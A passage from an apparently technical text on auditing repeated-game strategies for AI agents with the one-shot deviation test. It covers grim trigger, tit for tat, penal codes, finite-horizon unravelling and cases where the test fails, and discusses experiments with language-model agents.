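Under two-round punishment, both agents cooperate until somebody defects, then both defect for two rounds, and then they cooperate again whatever happened in those two rounds. The machine has a cooperation state and two punishment states, P₁ and P₂. At δ = 0.9 the cooperation state is worth 3. In P₂ an agent gets 1 and then returns to cooperation, so P₂ is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8. In P₁ it gets 1 and then enters P₂, so P₁ is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.62. An agent that defects in the cooperation state gets 5 once and then enters P₁, which is worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 2.62 = 2.858. This is less than 3, so the cooperation state passes the test.

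The table gives the results for all four strategies at δ = 0.9. Both agents in a pair follow the same strategy. The figures are discounted average payoffs from the current round onward, for the agent that considers deviating.

| Strategy | State | Follow the rule | Deviate once | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Cooperation | 3.00 | 1.40 | passes |
| | Punishment | 1.00 | 0.90 | passes |
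| Tit for tat | After mutual cooperation | 3.00 | 2.63 | passes |
| | Agent is due to retaliate | 2.63 | 3.00 | fails |
| | Partner is due to retaliate | 2.37 | 1.00 | passes |
| | After mutual defection | 1.00 | 2.37 | fails |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Cooperation | 3.00 | 3.02 | fails |
| | Mutual defection | 2.80 | 2.52 | passes |
| Two-round punishment | Cooperation | 3.00 | 2.86 | passes |
| | First punishment round | 2.62 | 2.52 | passes |
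| | Second punishment round | 2.80 | 2.70 | passes |

### Punishing for one round, two rounds or forever

A defection from mutual cooperation raises the agent's payoff by 2 for one round. Each later round of mutual defection then costs it 2, because it gets 1 instead of 3. If the punishment lasts k rounds, the defection doesn't pay as long as

δ + δ² + … + δᵏ ≥ 1.

With two rounds of punishment, this holds when δ is at least about 0.618. With three rounds, the threshold falls to about 0.544. Grim trigger punishes forever, so the sum becomes δ/(1−δ) and the threshold is 1/2.

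Grim trigger and the two-round rule pass in their punishment states at every δ, because an agent that cooperates during the punishment loses 1 immediately and gains nothing later.

Win-stay lose-shift corresponds to k = 1. An agent using it repeats its last action after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after a payoff of 0 or 1. When one of two such agents defects alone, it gets 5 and defects again, while the other gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, both switch, and cooperation resumes. The condition for k = 1 is δ ≥ 1, so the cooperation state fails the test at every δ below 1. The gain from a single defection is 2(1−δ)², which is 0.02 at δ = 0.9 and 0.0002 at δ = 0.99.

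The agent can collect this small gain again every other round. If it defects whenever the machine returns to the cooperation state, it gets 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which amounts to permanent defection. Its discounted average is then (5 + δ)/(1 + δ), or 3.105 at δ = 0.9. The total gain of 0.105 is about five times the one-shot gain of 0.02. It is well below the approximate principle's limit of 0.02/(1−0.9) = 0.2 because the agent can collect the 0.02 only in alternate rounds.

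The same arithmetic explains a result in the study by Pal and colleagues. In their one-round experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 played a rule called Forgiver, which defects after being exploited and otherwise cooperates. Against this rule, too, a permanent defector gets 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. If play never stops, that averages exactly 3, the same as cooperation, and the researchers classify the rule as a Nash equilibrium. With a 1 percent chance of stopping, δ is 0.99 and permanent defection earns 3.01, so the rule is no longer an equilibrium. All five models' strategies were Nash equilibria without a stopping chance, but only two were with it. For Forgiver, at least, the classification changes because defection earns about a third of one percent more than cooperation.

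When the researchers told the models the stopping chance, Llama 3.3 played grim trigger at all four values tested (1, 10, 20 and 50 percent), and its strategy was a Nash equilibrium each time. A 50 percent stopping chance means δ = 1/2, where grim trigger only just passes.

### Why tit for tat fails

If both agents play tit for tat and agent 1 defects once, agent 2 defects in the next round while agent 1 copies agent 2's earlier cooperation. Agent 1 then defects in response, and the two take turns defecting forever. From any round in this cycle, the agent about to defect gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 5/(1+δ). The other agent gets 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, which is worth 5δ/(1+δ). At δ = 0.9, these values are 2.63 and 2.37.

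An agent that is due to retaliate therefore does better by forgiving, because both agents then return to mutual cooperation, which is worth 3. After a round of mutual defection, tit for tat prescribes defection forever, which is worth 1. An agent that instead cooperates once starts the alternation and gets 2.37.

Tit for tat fails the one-shot deviation test at every discount factor δ. It passes after mutual cooperation only if 3 ≥ 5/(1+δ), which requires δ to be at least 2/3, and after mutual defection only if 1 ≥ 5δ/(1+δ), which requires δ to be at most 1/4.

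*Modeling strategic behavior* has another way to run the tests that makes the problem easier to see. For each state, add the future to the stage game by replacing the payoffs in each cell with (1−δ) times the current payoff plus δ times the value of the state that the cell leads to. The strategies are subgame perfect if and only if, in every state, the prescribed actions are a Nash equilibrium of this one-round game. Under tit for tat the next state depends only on what the agents do now, so all four states share the same game. At δ = 0.9 it is:

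| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2.37, 2.63 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 2.63, 2.37 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now better for each agent whatever the other does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Tit for tat prescribes a different pair of actions in each of its four states, so three of those pairs are not equilibria.

Viewed from the first round, a pair of tit-for-tat agents is still a Nash equilibrium when δ is at least 2/3, because no plan that starts with a defection earns more than 3. But the threat to retaliate is weak. If agent 1's owner expects agent 2's owner to notice that forgiving earns more than retaliating, and to override the retaliation each time, agent 1 can defect in every round and earn 5 each time.

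The order of moves also matters. *Modeling strategic behavior* analyses a prisoner's dilemma in which the players take turns to choose and each action stays in force until its owner's next turn. If both players copy the other's current action, a defection leads to lasting mutual defection instead of an alternation. With payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting alone and −x for being exploited, copying passes every test if x is at least 1 and δ lies between 1/3 and x/(2+x). For x = 4 the upper limit is 2/3, above which players would rather forgive a defection than copy it. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for being exploited, copying fails even when the players take turns, because δ would have to be both at least 1/2 and at most 1/3.

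### Abreu's simple penal codes

The four checks are special cases of a general question: which punishments can keep a given course of play going? A strategy could prescribe a different punishment for every deviation and every history. *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) showed that, for strategies without randomness, almost all of this variety is unnecessary. The paper defines a simple strategy profile, which for n players consists of n + 1 paths, each an infinite sequence of actions for all players. Five pricing agents would therefore need six paths. One path is the intended one, and each of the others is a punishment path for one player. Whenever player i deviates alone, whether from the intended path or from a punishment already under way, everyone starts player i's punishment path from the beginning.

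Abreu's main theorem is that any path produced by a subgame-perfect equilibrium can also be produced by a simple profile that is subgame perfect. With discounting, each player has a worst subgame-perfect equilibrium. Under the original strategies, the punishment after a deviation by player i is itself a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the remaining game, so it gives player i at least as much as player i's worst one. Replacing it with the worst one therefore deters deviations at least as well. Abreu concludes that the punishment need not depend on which deviation player i made.

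Testing a simple profile comes down to one inequality. On every path, in every round, for every player i and every alternative action,

(1−δ) × (one-round gain) ≤ δ × (value of continuing on the path − value of player i's punishment path).

For mutual cooperation at δ = 0.9, the left side is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The right side is 0.9 × (3 − 1) = 1.8 if the threat is permanent mutual defection, 0.9 × (3 − 2.62) = 0.342 if it is two rounds of mutual defection, and 0.9 × (3 − 2.8) = 0.18 if it is one round. With the one-round threat, the right side is 0.02 too small, and this difference is the gain from a single defection against win-stay lose-shift.

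Subgame perfection limits how severe a punishment can be. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can always secure 1 per round by defecting, whatever its partner does. *Modeling strategic behavior* proves that every state of a subgame-perfect machine must be worth at least this guaranteed payoff to each player. An auditor can use this as a quick screen before running any test. The earlier rule about making amends fails the screen at every δ because it gives the offender 0 per round.

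Permanent mutual defection has a value of exactly 1, so it is the worst punishment available, and grim trigger already uses it. Therefore, no rule can sustain cooperation in every round as a subgame-perfect equilibrium when δ is below 1/2. The other rules require a higher δ because their punishments are milder, but they also lose less value when something goes wrong. After one accidental defection, two grim-trigger agents each have a continuation value of 1, compared with 2.62 under the two-round rule. If a fault causes a defection in one round out of a hundred, grim trigger ends cooperation after a hundred rounds on average.

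### Deviations from the punishment

Returning to an equilibrium of the stage game is the easiest punishment to justify, since no player gains by deviating from it alone. Fudenberg and Maskin credit Friedman with showing that this punishment can support any outcome that all players prefer to such an equilibrium, provided they are patient enough. If the equilibrium payoffs are too high to deter deviation, players must punish by acting against their immediate interest, and they then need a further incentive to carry out the punishment.

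*Modeling strategic behavior* constructs such a case with three actions, A, B and C. The only equilibrium of the stage game is for both players to choose A, which gives each 4. Under the strategy being tested, both choose B, which gives each only 2, so switching to A after a deviation would reward it. The strategy instead requires both to choose C after any deviation, which gives each −1, and to return to B once both have chosen C in the same round. A player that switches from B to A gets 3 in that round. A player that doesn't choose C when the other does gets 1 instead of −1.

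The on-path test passes when δ is at least 1/3. At δ = 0.4, for example, a player that switches to A once and then accepts the punishment gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.88, less than the 2 from choosing B. But if it switches to A and then refuses C forever, it gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, so the strategies are not a Nash equilibrium at this δ. They are a Nash equilibrium only when δ is at least 1/2. The test in the punishment state passes only when δ is at least 2/3. At δ = 0.6, for example, accepting the punishment is worth 0.8, but delaying it by one round is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88.

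A player that would gain in the current round by refusing its own punishment may still accept it, because refusing restarts the punishment and delays the return to better times. Abreu notes that this restart alone may be enough to deter refusal. It works only if the punishment path improves later on, which is why economists speak of a stick and a carrot. Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) extend the idea to games whose stage game changes over time and whose players can pay each other money. They show that equilibria with stick-and-carrot penal codes achieve every payoff that equilibria based on public information can achieve, and they develop algorithms to find them.

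### What a designer can do about a failed state

The most direct remedy is to change the rule where it fails. Adding a second round of mutual defection is enough to fix win-stay lose-shift at δ = 0.9. Tit for tat fails because it doesn't track which agent defected first, and *Modeling strategic behavior* corrects this with a three-state machine. Both agents cooperate until one defects alone. The offender must then cooperate for one round while the other defects, after which both cooperate again. If the offender defects instead, the same requirement applies in the next round. The rule ignores simultaneous defections during mutual cooperation, which a one-shot deviation by one agent can't cause.

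At δ = 0.9 this rule passes in every state. In the cooperation state, following it yields 3 and defecting yields 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.93. An offender gets 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 by cooperating while it is punished and 0.1 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.53 by defecting. The punishing agent gets 3.2 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so it now does better by retaliating. The rule passes at any δ from 2/3 upward. One round of punishment is enough here because the offender loses 3 in that round, compared with 2 under win-stay lose-shift. According to the textbook, the success of a one-round punishment depends on the particular numbers, at least for its own version of the payoffs.

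The repaired rule also resists renegotiation, which one-shot tests don't measure because they change only one agent's action. After a defection under grim trigger, both agents would gain by agreeing to start again, so they may not carry out the threat if they can talk to each other. The two-round rule has the same weakness. Under the repaired rule, when an offender owes a round, the other agent expects 3.2 and would lose by agreeing to cancel it. In 1989, Farrell and Maskin called an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if no state of its machine is better for everyone than another. *Modeling strategic behavior* confirms that its three-state rule meets this condition and that grim trigger does not.

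A designer who controls the environment can change the payoffs instead. Suppose a trading platform fines an agent 0.2 whenever it defects alone. The temptation payoff falls from 5 to 4.8, and win-stay lose-shift passes at δ = 0.9, which is now its threshold. A fine of 0.5 lowers the threshold to δ = 0.75. Tit for tat is harder to fix this way. If defecting alone still pays 5 and being exploited pays 0, it passes all its tests at δ = 0.9 only if mutual cooperation pays exactly 5/1.9, about 2.63, and mutual defection exactly 4.5/1.9, about 2.37. Each agent is then indifferent between cooperating and defecting in every state, and even a slight change in one payoff makes some test fail.

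The designer may also accept the gain. Against win-stay lose-shift at δ = 0.9, no plan earns more than 3.105, which is 3.5 percent above the payoff from cooperation. At δ = 0.99 the margin is about 0.3 percent, and retraining an agent could easily cost more than that. But a small gain for the deviator may come with a large loss for its partner. At δ = 0.9, a permanent defector earns 3.105, while its win-stay lose-shift partner gets 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which lowers the partner's discounted average from 3 to 0.47. A designer responsible for both agents should calculate the partner's loss before accepting the deviator's gain.

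## Games with a known last round

Grim trigger passes every one-shot deviation test in the open-ended prisoner's dilemma when δ is at least 1/2. If both agents know that the game stops after round ten, the strategy no longer passes them all, even when the agents give all ten rounds equal weight.

The one-shot deviation principle holds in a game with a known last round, even without discounting, because a plan for a ten-round game, for example, can depart from a strategy in at most ten rounds. Continuity at infinity, the condition in Manea's theorem, holds automatically because two courses of play that agree through the last round are identical. A known last round does change which strategies pass the tests. From here on, payoffs in fixed-length games are undiscounted totals.

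### Unravelling from round ten

A complete audit of the ten-round game takes 349,525 tests per agent, one at each history. Under grim trigger, only the round number and whether anyone has defected matter, so there are just 19 distinct cases to test. Ten are on the cooperative path, one for each round, and nine are in the punishment state, which can occur only in rounds 2 through 10.

The punishment cases all pass, as they do in the open-ended game. On the cooperative path, an agent that defects in round 8 gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 over the last three rounds instead of 9. In round 9 it gets 5 + 1 = 6, the same as from cooperating twice. In round 10 it gets 5 instead of 3, and its partner has no later round in which to punish it. The audit therefore flags only one of the 349,525 histories, the one with nine rounds of mutual cooperation.

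A designer might repair the rule by prescribing defection in round 10. But then defecting in round 9 no longer reduces the agent's payoff in round 10, so the rule fails the test in round 9, where the agent gains 2 by defecting. The table shows how much an agent gains by changing one action on the path of play, under the original rule and each of the first three repairs.

| Both agents cooperate through | Round 7 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
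|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 10 (grim trigger) | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Round 9 | −2 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Round 8 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Round 7 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each repair moves the failure one round earlier. After ten repairs no cooperation is left, and constant defection passes the test everywhere. Every repair removes a chance for one agent to gain 2, but since both agents adopt it, each ends up with 2 less. Over the ten repairs, each agent's total falls from 30 to 10.

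In round 10, defecting pays more after every history, so any strategy that passes the test must always defect there. Nothing the agents do in round 9 can then affect what they do in round 10, so they must also defect in round 9, and so on back to round 1. Game theorists call this reasoning from the last round to the first "backward induction" and the resulting collapse of cooperation "unravelling".

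Threats that nobody would carry out can't sustain cooperation either. Suppose two deterministic strategies form a Nash equilibrium in which some agent cooperates on path. In the last round where this happens, that agent could defect instead, gain at least 1, and keep defecting. It would then get at least 1 in every later round, which is all it would have gotten by cooperating. So even Nash equilibrium, the weaker requirement, allows only defection on path.

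How much a failure in round 10 matters depends on how the gain from deviating is measured. Against grim trigger, no plan gains more than 2 in total, whether the game lasts ten rounds or a thousand. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, compare two ways of tolerating such gains. A limit on the average gain per round can allow a large total in a long game. A limit on the total prevents this, but the permitted gain may be large compared with the payoffs that remain near the end. Here a gain of 2 is under 7 percent of the 30 that an agent earns by cooperating for ten rounds, but two thirds of the 3 it earns in the last one. If players tolerate a suitable fixed total, long finite games can again support nearly every payoff that patient players could reach in an infinite game.

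### When the last rounds can carry a threat

Unravelling starts because round 10 has only one possible outcome. If each agent can also shut down for a round, which gives both agents 0 whatever the other does, the stage game has two equilibria. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium and gives each agent 1. Mutual shutdown is also an equilibrium because neither agent can improve on 0 alone.

Suppose both agents cooperate in rounds 1 to 7 and defect in rounds 8 to 10, and if either deviates during the first seven rounds, both shut down for the rest of the game. An agent that defects in round 7 gets 5 and then nothing, while following the rule gives it 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6. Defecting earlier loses more. The last three rounds and the shutdown also pass the one-shot deviation test, because mutual defection and mutual shutdown are both equilibria of the stage game. Each agent earns 24 in total, compared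 with 10 from constant defection. With only two closing rounds of defection, deviating in the last cooperative round would exactly break even.

The closing phase lasts three rounds regardless of the game's length. In a 100-round game, each agent earns 97 × 3 + 3 = 294, an average of 2.94 per round. More generally, Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved in *Finitely Repeated Games* that, under weak conditions, a subgame-perfect equilibrium of a long enough finite game can bring average payoffs close to any feasible payoffs that give each player more than it can guarantee itself.

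Their main condition is that every player has two stage-game equilibria that give it different payoffs. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, explains how the proof uses these equilibria. Near the end of the game, the players threaten to play a deviator's worst equilibrium for a fixed number of rounds instead of cycling through everyone's best equilibria. Earlier in the game, the punishments used in infinitely repeated games still work.

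Smith also shows that the condition is stronger than necessary. In a three-player example, only player 3 has equilibria with different payoffs, 2 and 3. The threat of losing the higher payoff can make player 3 take an action it dislikes for several rounds. During those rounds, player 2's equilibrium payoff in the game between players 1 and 2 is 1 instead of 2, so the others can threaten player 2 with the lower payoff. When players 2 and 3 both cooperate, player 1's best payoff drops from 2 to 0, so they can discipline player 1 as well. Building up these threats takes time. Without discounting, player 2 has more than one possible equilibrium payoff only in games of at least 5 rounds, and player 1 only in games of at least 19.

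If no such chain reaches a player, that player gets its only stage-game equilibrium payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, however long the game. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the chain cannot start. An auditor of a fixed-length game can therefore first check whether the stage game has only one equilibrium. If it does, no strategy that prescribes anything else can pass every test.

### Fixed and random endings

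If the ending is random and play continues after each round with probability 0.9, that probability serves as δ and grim trigger passes, even though the game still lasts ten rounds on average. After nine rounds of cooperation, agents in the fixed-length game have only one round left, but agents about to start the tenth round of the random game still expect to play ten more, including that one. A defection there puts all the later rounds at risk.

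*Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, points out that few economies have a known end date, and that the inductive argument fails without a last period. Software can have a last period that its designers hardly think about. For example, a trading platform might continue with probability 0.9 after each round but always stop at round 50. Only about 0.6 percent of games get that far. Grim trigger still fails in round 50, where defecting gains 2, and in round 49, where defecting gains 0.2 because the punishment arrives only nine times in ten. Repairing these failures eventually results in defection in every round, as in the ten-round game.

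Removing the last round does not always make cooperation sustainable. Benoît and Krishna's 1998 paper describes an infinite game in which the chance of continuing after round t is 1/2 + γᵗ/2, for some γ between 0 and 1. This chance starts high if γ is near 1 and falls towards 1/2. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a player that cooperates alone gets −3. Patient players can sustain cooperation if a player that defects alone gets 4, but not if it gets 5, no matter how slowly the chance of continuing declines.

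Late in the game, players expect only slightly more than one further round, so a defection risks a little over 2 in future payoffs. That is just enough to deter a gain of 4 − 2 = 2, but too little to deter a gain of 3. When the gain is 3, cooperation must stop at some late round, which then acts as a known last round, so cooperation fails in every earlier round too. Benoît and Krishna conclude that the useful question is whether the closing part of a game contains a severe enough threat, whatever its length.

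An audit result therefore applies only to the ending rule that was tested. Grim trigger can pass in an open-ended game at δ = 0.9 and fail in a ten-round game, even though the agent is unchanged. A rule can also pass in a ten-round game and fail in an open-ended one. Suppose agents following the shutdown rule defect only once someone announces that three rounds remain. This rule passes in a ten-round game without discounting. In an open-ended game with no announcement, the agents cooperate forever, and the rule passes only if δ is at least 0.4. At lower values, the game usually ends after one or two rounds, so an agent does better by defecting immediately for a payoff of 5.

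Conformance tests have a similar problem. An agent that defects in round 10 of a ten-round test may be defecting because the test is about to end, and might well cooperate in round 10 of a deployment with no fixed end. The auditor should record both when play stops and what the agent knows about when it stops.

### Cooperation that lasts until near the end

People do not usually play the way backward induction prescribes. Szabó and Fáth note in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that experimenters frequently observe cooperation in the finite prisoner's dilemma, even though constant defection is its only subgame-perfect outcome. They call this the backward induction paradox and suggest that either the game is the wrong model of the situation or the players do not meet the theory's assumptions about rationality.

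Doubt about the partner can be enough to sustain cooperation before the last round. Suppose agent 2 will certainly cooperate in round 9 if nobody has defected. With probability p it will follow grim trigger to the end, and otherwise it will defect in round 10. If agent 1 cooperates in round 9 and defects in round 10, it expects 3 + 5p + (1 − p) = 4 + 4p. If it defects in both rounds, it gets 6. Cooperating in round 9 is worthwhile when p is at least 1/2. In longer games, less doubt is enough. Benoît and Krishna show that even a very small chance of facing players who don't care about their payoffs can support nearly any outcome, and that this doubt need only concern the closing part of the game. They also think that models with such doubts fit observed play better than infinite games do, since people in finite dilemmas tend to change their behaviour towards the end.

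Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment with language-model agents, reported in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*. Two agents repeatedly chose how much to produce. Each unit earned its producer 15 minus the total quantity, so any extra output by one agent reduced the other's profit. In the stage game's only equilibrium, each agent produces 5 and earns 25. If both produce 3.75, each earns 28.1. An agent that expects the other to produce 3.75 can earn the most in that round, 31.6, by producing 5.625.

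Both agents began by producing a quantity of 5. Agent 1 reduced its quantity to 4 in round 2, agent 2 followed, and by round 5 both produced 3.75. The experimenters then forced agent 2 up to 5.625 in round 6, the most profitable deviation for a single round. Agent 1 responded by producing 5. In round 7 the experimenters forced agent 2 down to 2.5, as a kind of apology, and agent 1 went back to 3.75.

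If agent 2 had deviated once, returned to 3.75 and met a quantity of 5 for one round, it would have gained 3.5 and then lost 4.7, so the retaliation would have made the deviation unprofitable. But the experiment doesn't show whether this would have happened, because the experimenters forced a second action instead of returning agent 2 to normal play, as a one-shot deviation requires. Agent 1 might have stopped punishing once agent 2 resumed 3.75, or it might have continued until it received an apology.

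Cooperation weakened near the announced end. One agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in round 9, and the quantity in the final round was 5.25, the best response to 4.5. If the game had ten rounds, as the study's runs of a second game did, and the agents threatened to return to 5 after any deviation, one-shot tests would fail in exactly the last two rounds, because a deviation gains 3.5 immediately and loses 3.1 in each later round. Full backward induction would have kept both agents at 5 from the start. Yao and colleagues report that the agents explicitly used backward induction in their written reasoning, but the quantities reflect only its last step or two.

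They explain the drift with a formula in which an agent's concern for its partner's profit shrinks in proportion to the rounds remaining, but their own estimates do not fit it well. In a ten-round game, the formula allows a weight on the partner's profit of at most 0.6 in round 5 and 0.2 in round 9, while the quantities imply 1.0 and 0.6. A sudden drop near the end fits these numbers better than a steady decline.

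The evidence has other weaknesses. The agents ran on Gemini Pro, and the study mentions similar results with other models. It doesn't give the number of runs or error margins for the forced deviation or the final rounds, or state which prompt the agents had in these tests. A sample prompt for the second game, in which agents bid for shares of a resource, includes instructions to match low bids and to punish exploitation in the next round. If the producing agents had similar instructions, their retaliation shows that they followed them and is little evidence of what they would do without them.

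The agents' play depended on what they were told about the length of the game. When told to consider only the current round, they moved to the stage-game equilibrium. When they weren't told the number of rounds, they wavered between short-sighted and long-term play, and the result depended heavily on the model. An auditor testing an open-ended game therefore needs to do more than leave the ending out of the prompt. Stating a chance of stopping, as Pal and colleagues did, gives the agent a definite δ. Repeating the same forced deviation in a game with a fixed ending would show how much of the agent's response depends on the last round.

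## Long-run averages, shifting discount rates and unbounded payoffs

When the conditions of the one-shot deviation principle do not hold, an agent can pass every test and still gain from a longer deviation. This can happen if the agent cares about its long-run average payoff, if its payoffs can grow without limit, or if its discount rate shifts over time. Ray's proof uses a continuity assumption to cut an infinite plan short, and long-run averages and unbounded payoffs break that assumption. The proof also uses a consistency assumption to undo changes one at a time, and shifting discount rates break that one.

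### Averages that no single round can move

Suppose an agent picks 0 or 1 in every round and receives that number as its payoff. It cares only about its long-run average, the limit of its average payoff over T rounds as T grows. "Always 0" has a long-run average of 0. If the agent picks 1 once and then returns to 0, its average over T rounds rises by 1/T, which goes to 0 as T grows. "Always 0" therefore passes the one-shot deviation test at every history, even though "always 1" has a long-run average of 1.

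Picking 1 a million times wouldn't help either, since any finite number of changes leaves the long-run average at 0. The agent gains only if it keeps deviating forever, and stopping, however late, removes the whole gain.

With discounting, "always 0" fails the test at every δ below 1, because a single 1 in the first round raises the discounted average by 1 − δ.

The problem also arises in the prisoner's dilemma. Two unconditional cooperators that care about long-run average payoffs pass every one-shot test, because a single defection leaves the average at 3. Yet either could raise its average to 5 by defecting forever. Grim trigger passes for a better reason, since one defection sets off permanent punishment and lowers the average from 3 to 1. A single deviation can affect a long-run average only if it permanently changes later play.

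An auditor can fix this by counting how far each round's payoff lies above or below the average. Suppose the strategy has finitely many states and the same long-run average ρ from each of them. Each state w then has a differential value v(w), which satisfies

v(w) = payoff in this round − ρ + v(next state).

The auditor now checks whether another action would make the right-hand side larger than v(w). For "always 0", both ρ and v are 0, and picking 1 makes the right-hand side 1, so the strategy fails the test. Two unconditional cooperators also fail, because a defection yields 5 − 3 = 2 more than the average and does not reduce later payoffs.

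Passing this version of the test in every state rules out gains from longer deviations too. If no one-shot deviation is profitable, the agent's payoff in each round of any plan is at most ρ + v(current state) − v(next state). Over T rounds the intermediate values cancel, so the total is at most Tρ + v(first state) − v(last state). Dividing by T gives an average of at most ρ in the limit. Win-stay lose-shift only just passes, because an agent that defects gains 2 in that round and loses 2 in the next.

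### A debt that never comes due

Discounting isn't enough to make the one-shot deviation test valid if payoffs can grow without limit. Suppose an agent with debt D can either borrow or repay each round. Borrowing pays 1 and raises the debt to 2(D + 1). Repaying costs D and clears the debt. Let δ be 1/2, and measure payoffs as discounted sums without the factor 1 − δ.

Under the strategy "always repay", an agent with debt D pays D now and nothing afterwards, so its payoff is −D. If it borrows once and then returns to the strategy, it gets

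1 − ½ × 2(D + 1) = −D.

The deviation breaks even at every level of debt, so the strategy passes every test. But an agent that borrows forever gets 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, which is better than 0. The table shows what happens to an agent that starts without debt, borrows for some number of rounds and then repays.

| Rounds of borrowing | Discounted receipts | Debt at the end | Discounted repayment | Total |
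|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 14 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 2,046 | 1.998 | 0 |
| Forever | 2 | grows without limit | none | 2 |

Postponing the repayment doesn't make it matter less, because the debt grows about as fast as discounting shrinks it. Every plan that eventually repays for good gains exactly 0, and only the plan that never repays gains 2.

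An auditor who calculates values by solving equations can also go wrong when payoffs are unbounded. For "always borrow", the value of debt D must satisfy V(D) = 1 + ½V(2(D + 1)). The correct solution is V(D) = 2, but V(D) = −D also satisfies it. An auditor who found only the second solution would conclude that borrowing forever is no better than repaying. With finitely many states and δ below 1, the equations have a single solution, so the state-by-state procedure used for grim trigger and tit for tat avoids this problem.

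*Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game* gives two conditions under which such equations identify the true values. Upper-convergence requires that the most a player could gain from a change in later play shrinks to zero as play goes on. Lower-convergence requires that the most a player could lose from such a change shrinks to zero. The debt game violates lower-convergence because an agent that has borrowed for a thousand rounds can still lose the entire 2 by repaying. Lower-convergence alone is enough for step-by-step checks of subgame perfection.

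A debt ceiling makes the one-shot deviation test reliable again. Suppose the lender allows no debt above 14 and forces an agent that reaches 14 to repay. Payoffs now lie between −14 and 1, so the one-shot deviation principle applies. "Always repay" still passes every test, and no plan that deviates for more rounds beats it, because the agent can't borrow forever. If the lender merely refuses new loans at 14 and lets the debt stand, "always repay" is no longer optimal and fails the test, because repaying costs 14 now, while waiting one round before repaying costs only ½ × 14 = 7.

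In a repeated game with a fixed stage game and finitely many actions, payoffs are bounded because one combination of actions gives the highest payoff and another the lowest. Payoffs can be unbounded only if the choice of actions is unlimited or something, such as debt, accumulates from round to round. The proof still works when payoffs grow, as long as discounting outpaces the growth. If the largest possible payoff grows by 5 percent per round and δ is 0.9, its discounted value still falls by 5.5 percent per round, so the proof can cut an infinite plan short as before.

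### When the future counts half

A shifting discount rate can make the test fail even in a three-round game with small payoffs. Suppose an agent gives full weight to the current round and half weight to every later round. It can give up 0.4 in round 1 and 1 in round 2. If it does both, it receives 1.9 in round 3; otherwise it receives nothing.

The strategy "never pay" passes every test. Paying in round 1 and then returning to the strategy loses 0.4. If the agent has already paid in round 1, paying again in round 2 yields −1 + ½ × 1.9 = −0.05. If it hasn't, a payment in round 2 simply loses 1. Viewed from round 1, however, making both payments is worth

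−0.4 + ½ × (−1 + 1.9) = +0.05.

In round 1 the agent gives rounds 2 and 3 equal weight, so the second payment looks worthwhile. In round 2 it gives round 3 half the weight of the current round, so the same payment looks like a loss. Following the proof of the one-shot deviation principle, we would remove the second payment because it loses 0.05 as judged from round 2, but removing it lowers the agent's payoff by 0.45 as judged from round 1.

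With a constant discount factor, the test would find any profitable plan in this game. Making both payments is worthwhile from round 1 only if δ is at least about 0.79. The second payment alone is worthwhile once δ exceeds about 0.53, so whenever both are worthwhile, "never pay" would fail the test in round 2 after a first payment. The test also works if the discount factor varies from round to round, for example because the chance of continuing falls over time, as long as the relative weight of any two rounds does not depend on when the agent evaluates them.

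Whether the missed gain of 0.05 matters depends on whether the owner can change the agent's policy later. An owner who chooses the policy in round 1 and can't change it should make both payments. An owner who reconsiders every round will refuse the second payment, and won't make the first either if they foresee this. One-shot tests correctly predict what the reconsidering owner will do. If the owner can commit to a policy, the auditor has to compare complete plans from the first round.

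### Weak and very weak equilibria

Computer scientists often study games without discounting because they use these games to design controllers that run indefinitely. The players take turns choosing edges in a graph, and their payoffs depend on the resulting infinite path. Brihaye, Bruyère, Meunier and Raskin introduced weak and very weak subgame-perfect equilibria for such games in *Weak Subgame Perfect Equilibria and their Application to Quantitative Reachability*. A very weak equilibrium only has to withstand one-shot deviations, while a weak one has to withstand any finite number of changes to a player's strategy.

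They prove that the two kinds coincide for any payoffs. Undoing the last change requires only consistency, which their setting guarantees because each player has a fixed ranking of complete paths. An agent that gives future payoffs half weight has no such ranking, which is why it can gain from making two changes together even when neither change alone would help.

One of their examples shows that the full concept is stricter. Two agents take turns, starting with agent 1, and each can stop the game or pass. The payoffs below keep the rankings of the original example.

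| How the game ends | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 stops | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 2 stops | 2 | 1 |
| Nobody ever stops | 0 | 2 |

Suppose agent 1 always passes and agent 2 always stops. Agent 1 gets 2 and would get only 1 by stopping. If agent 2 passes once, agent 1 passes back and agent 2 then stops, so agent 2 still gets 1. The strategies therefore satisfy every one-shot test, even though agent 2 could get 2 by passing forever.

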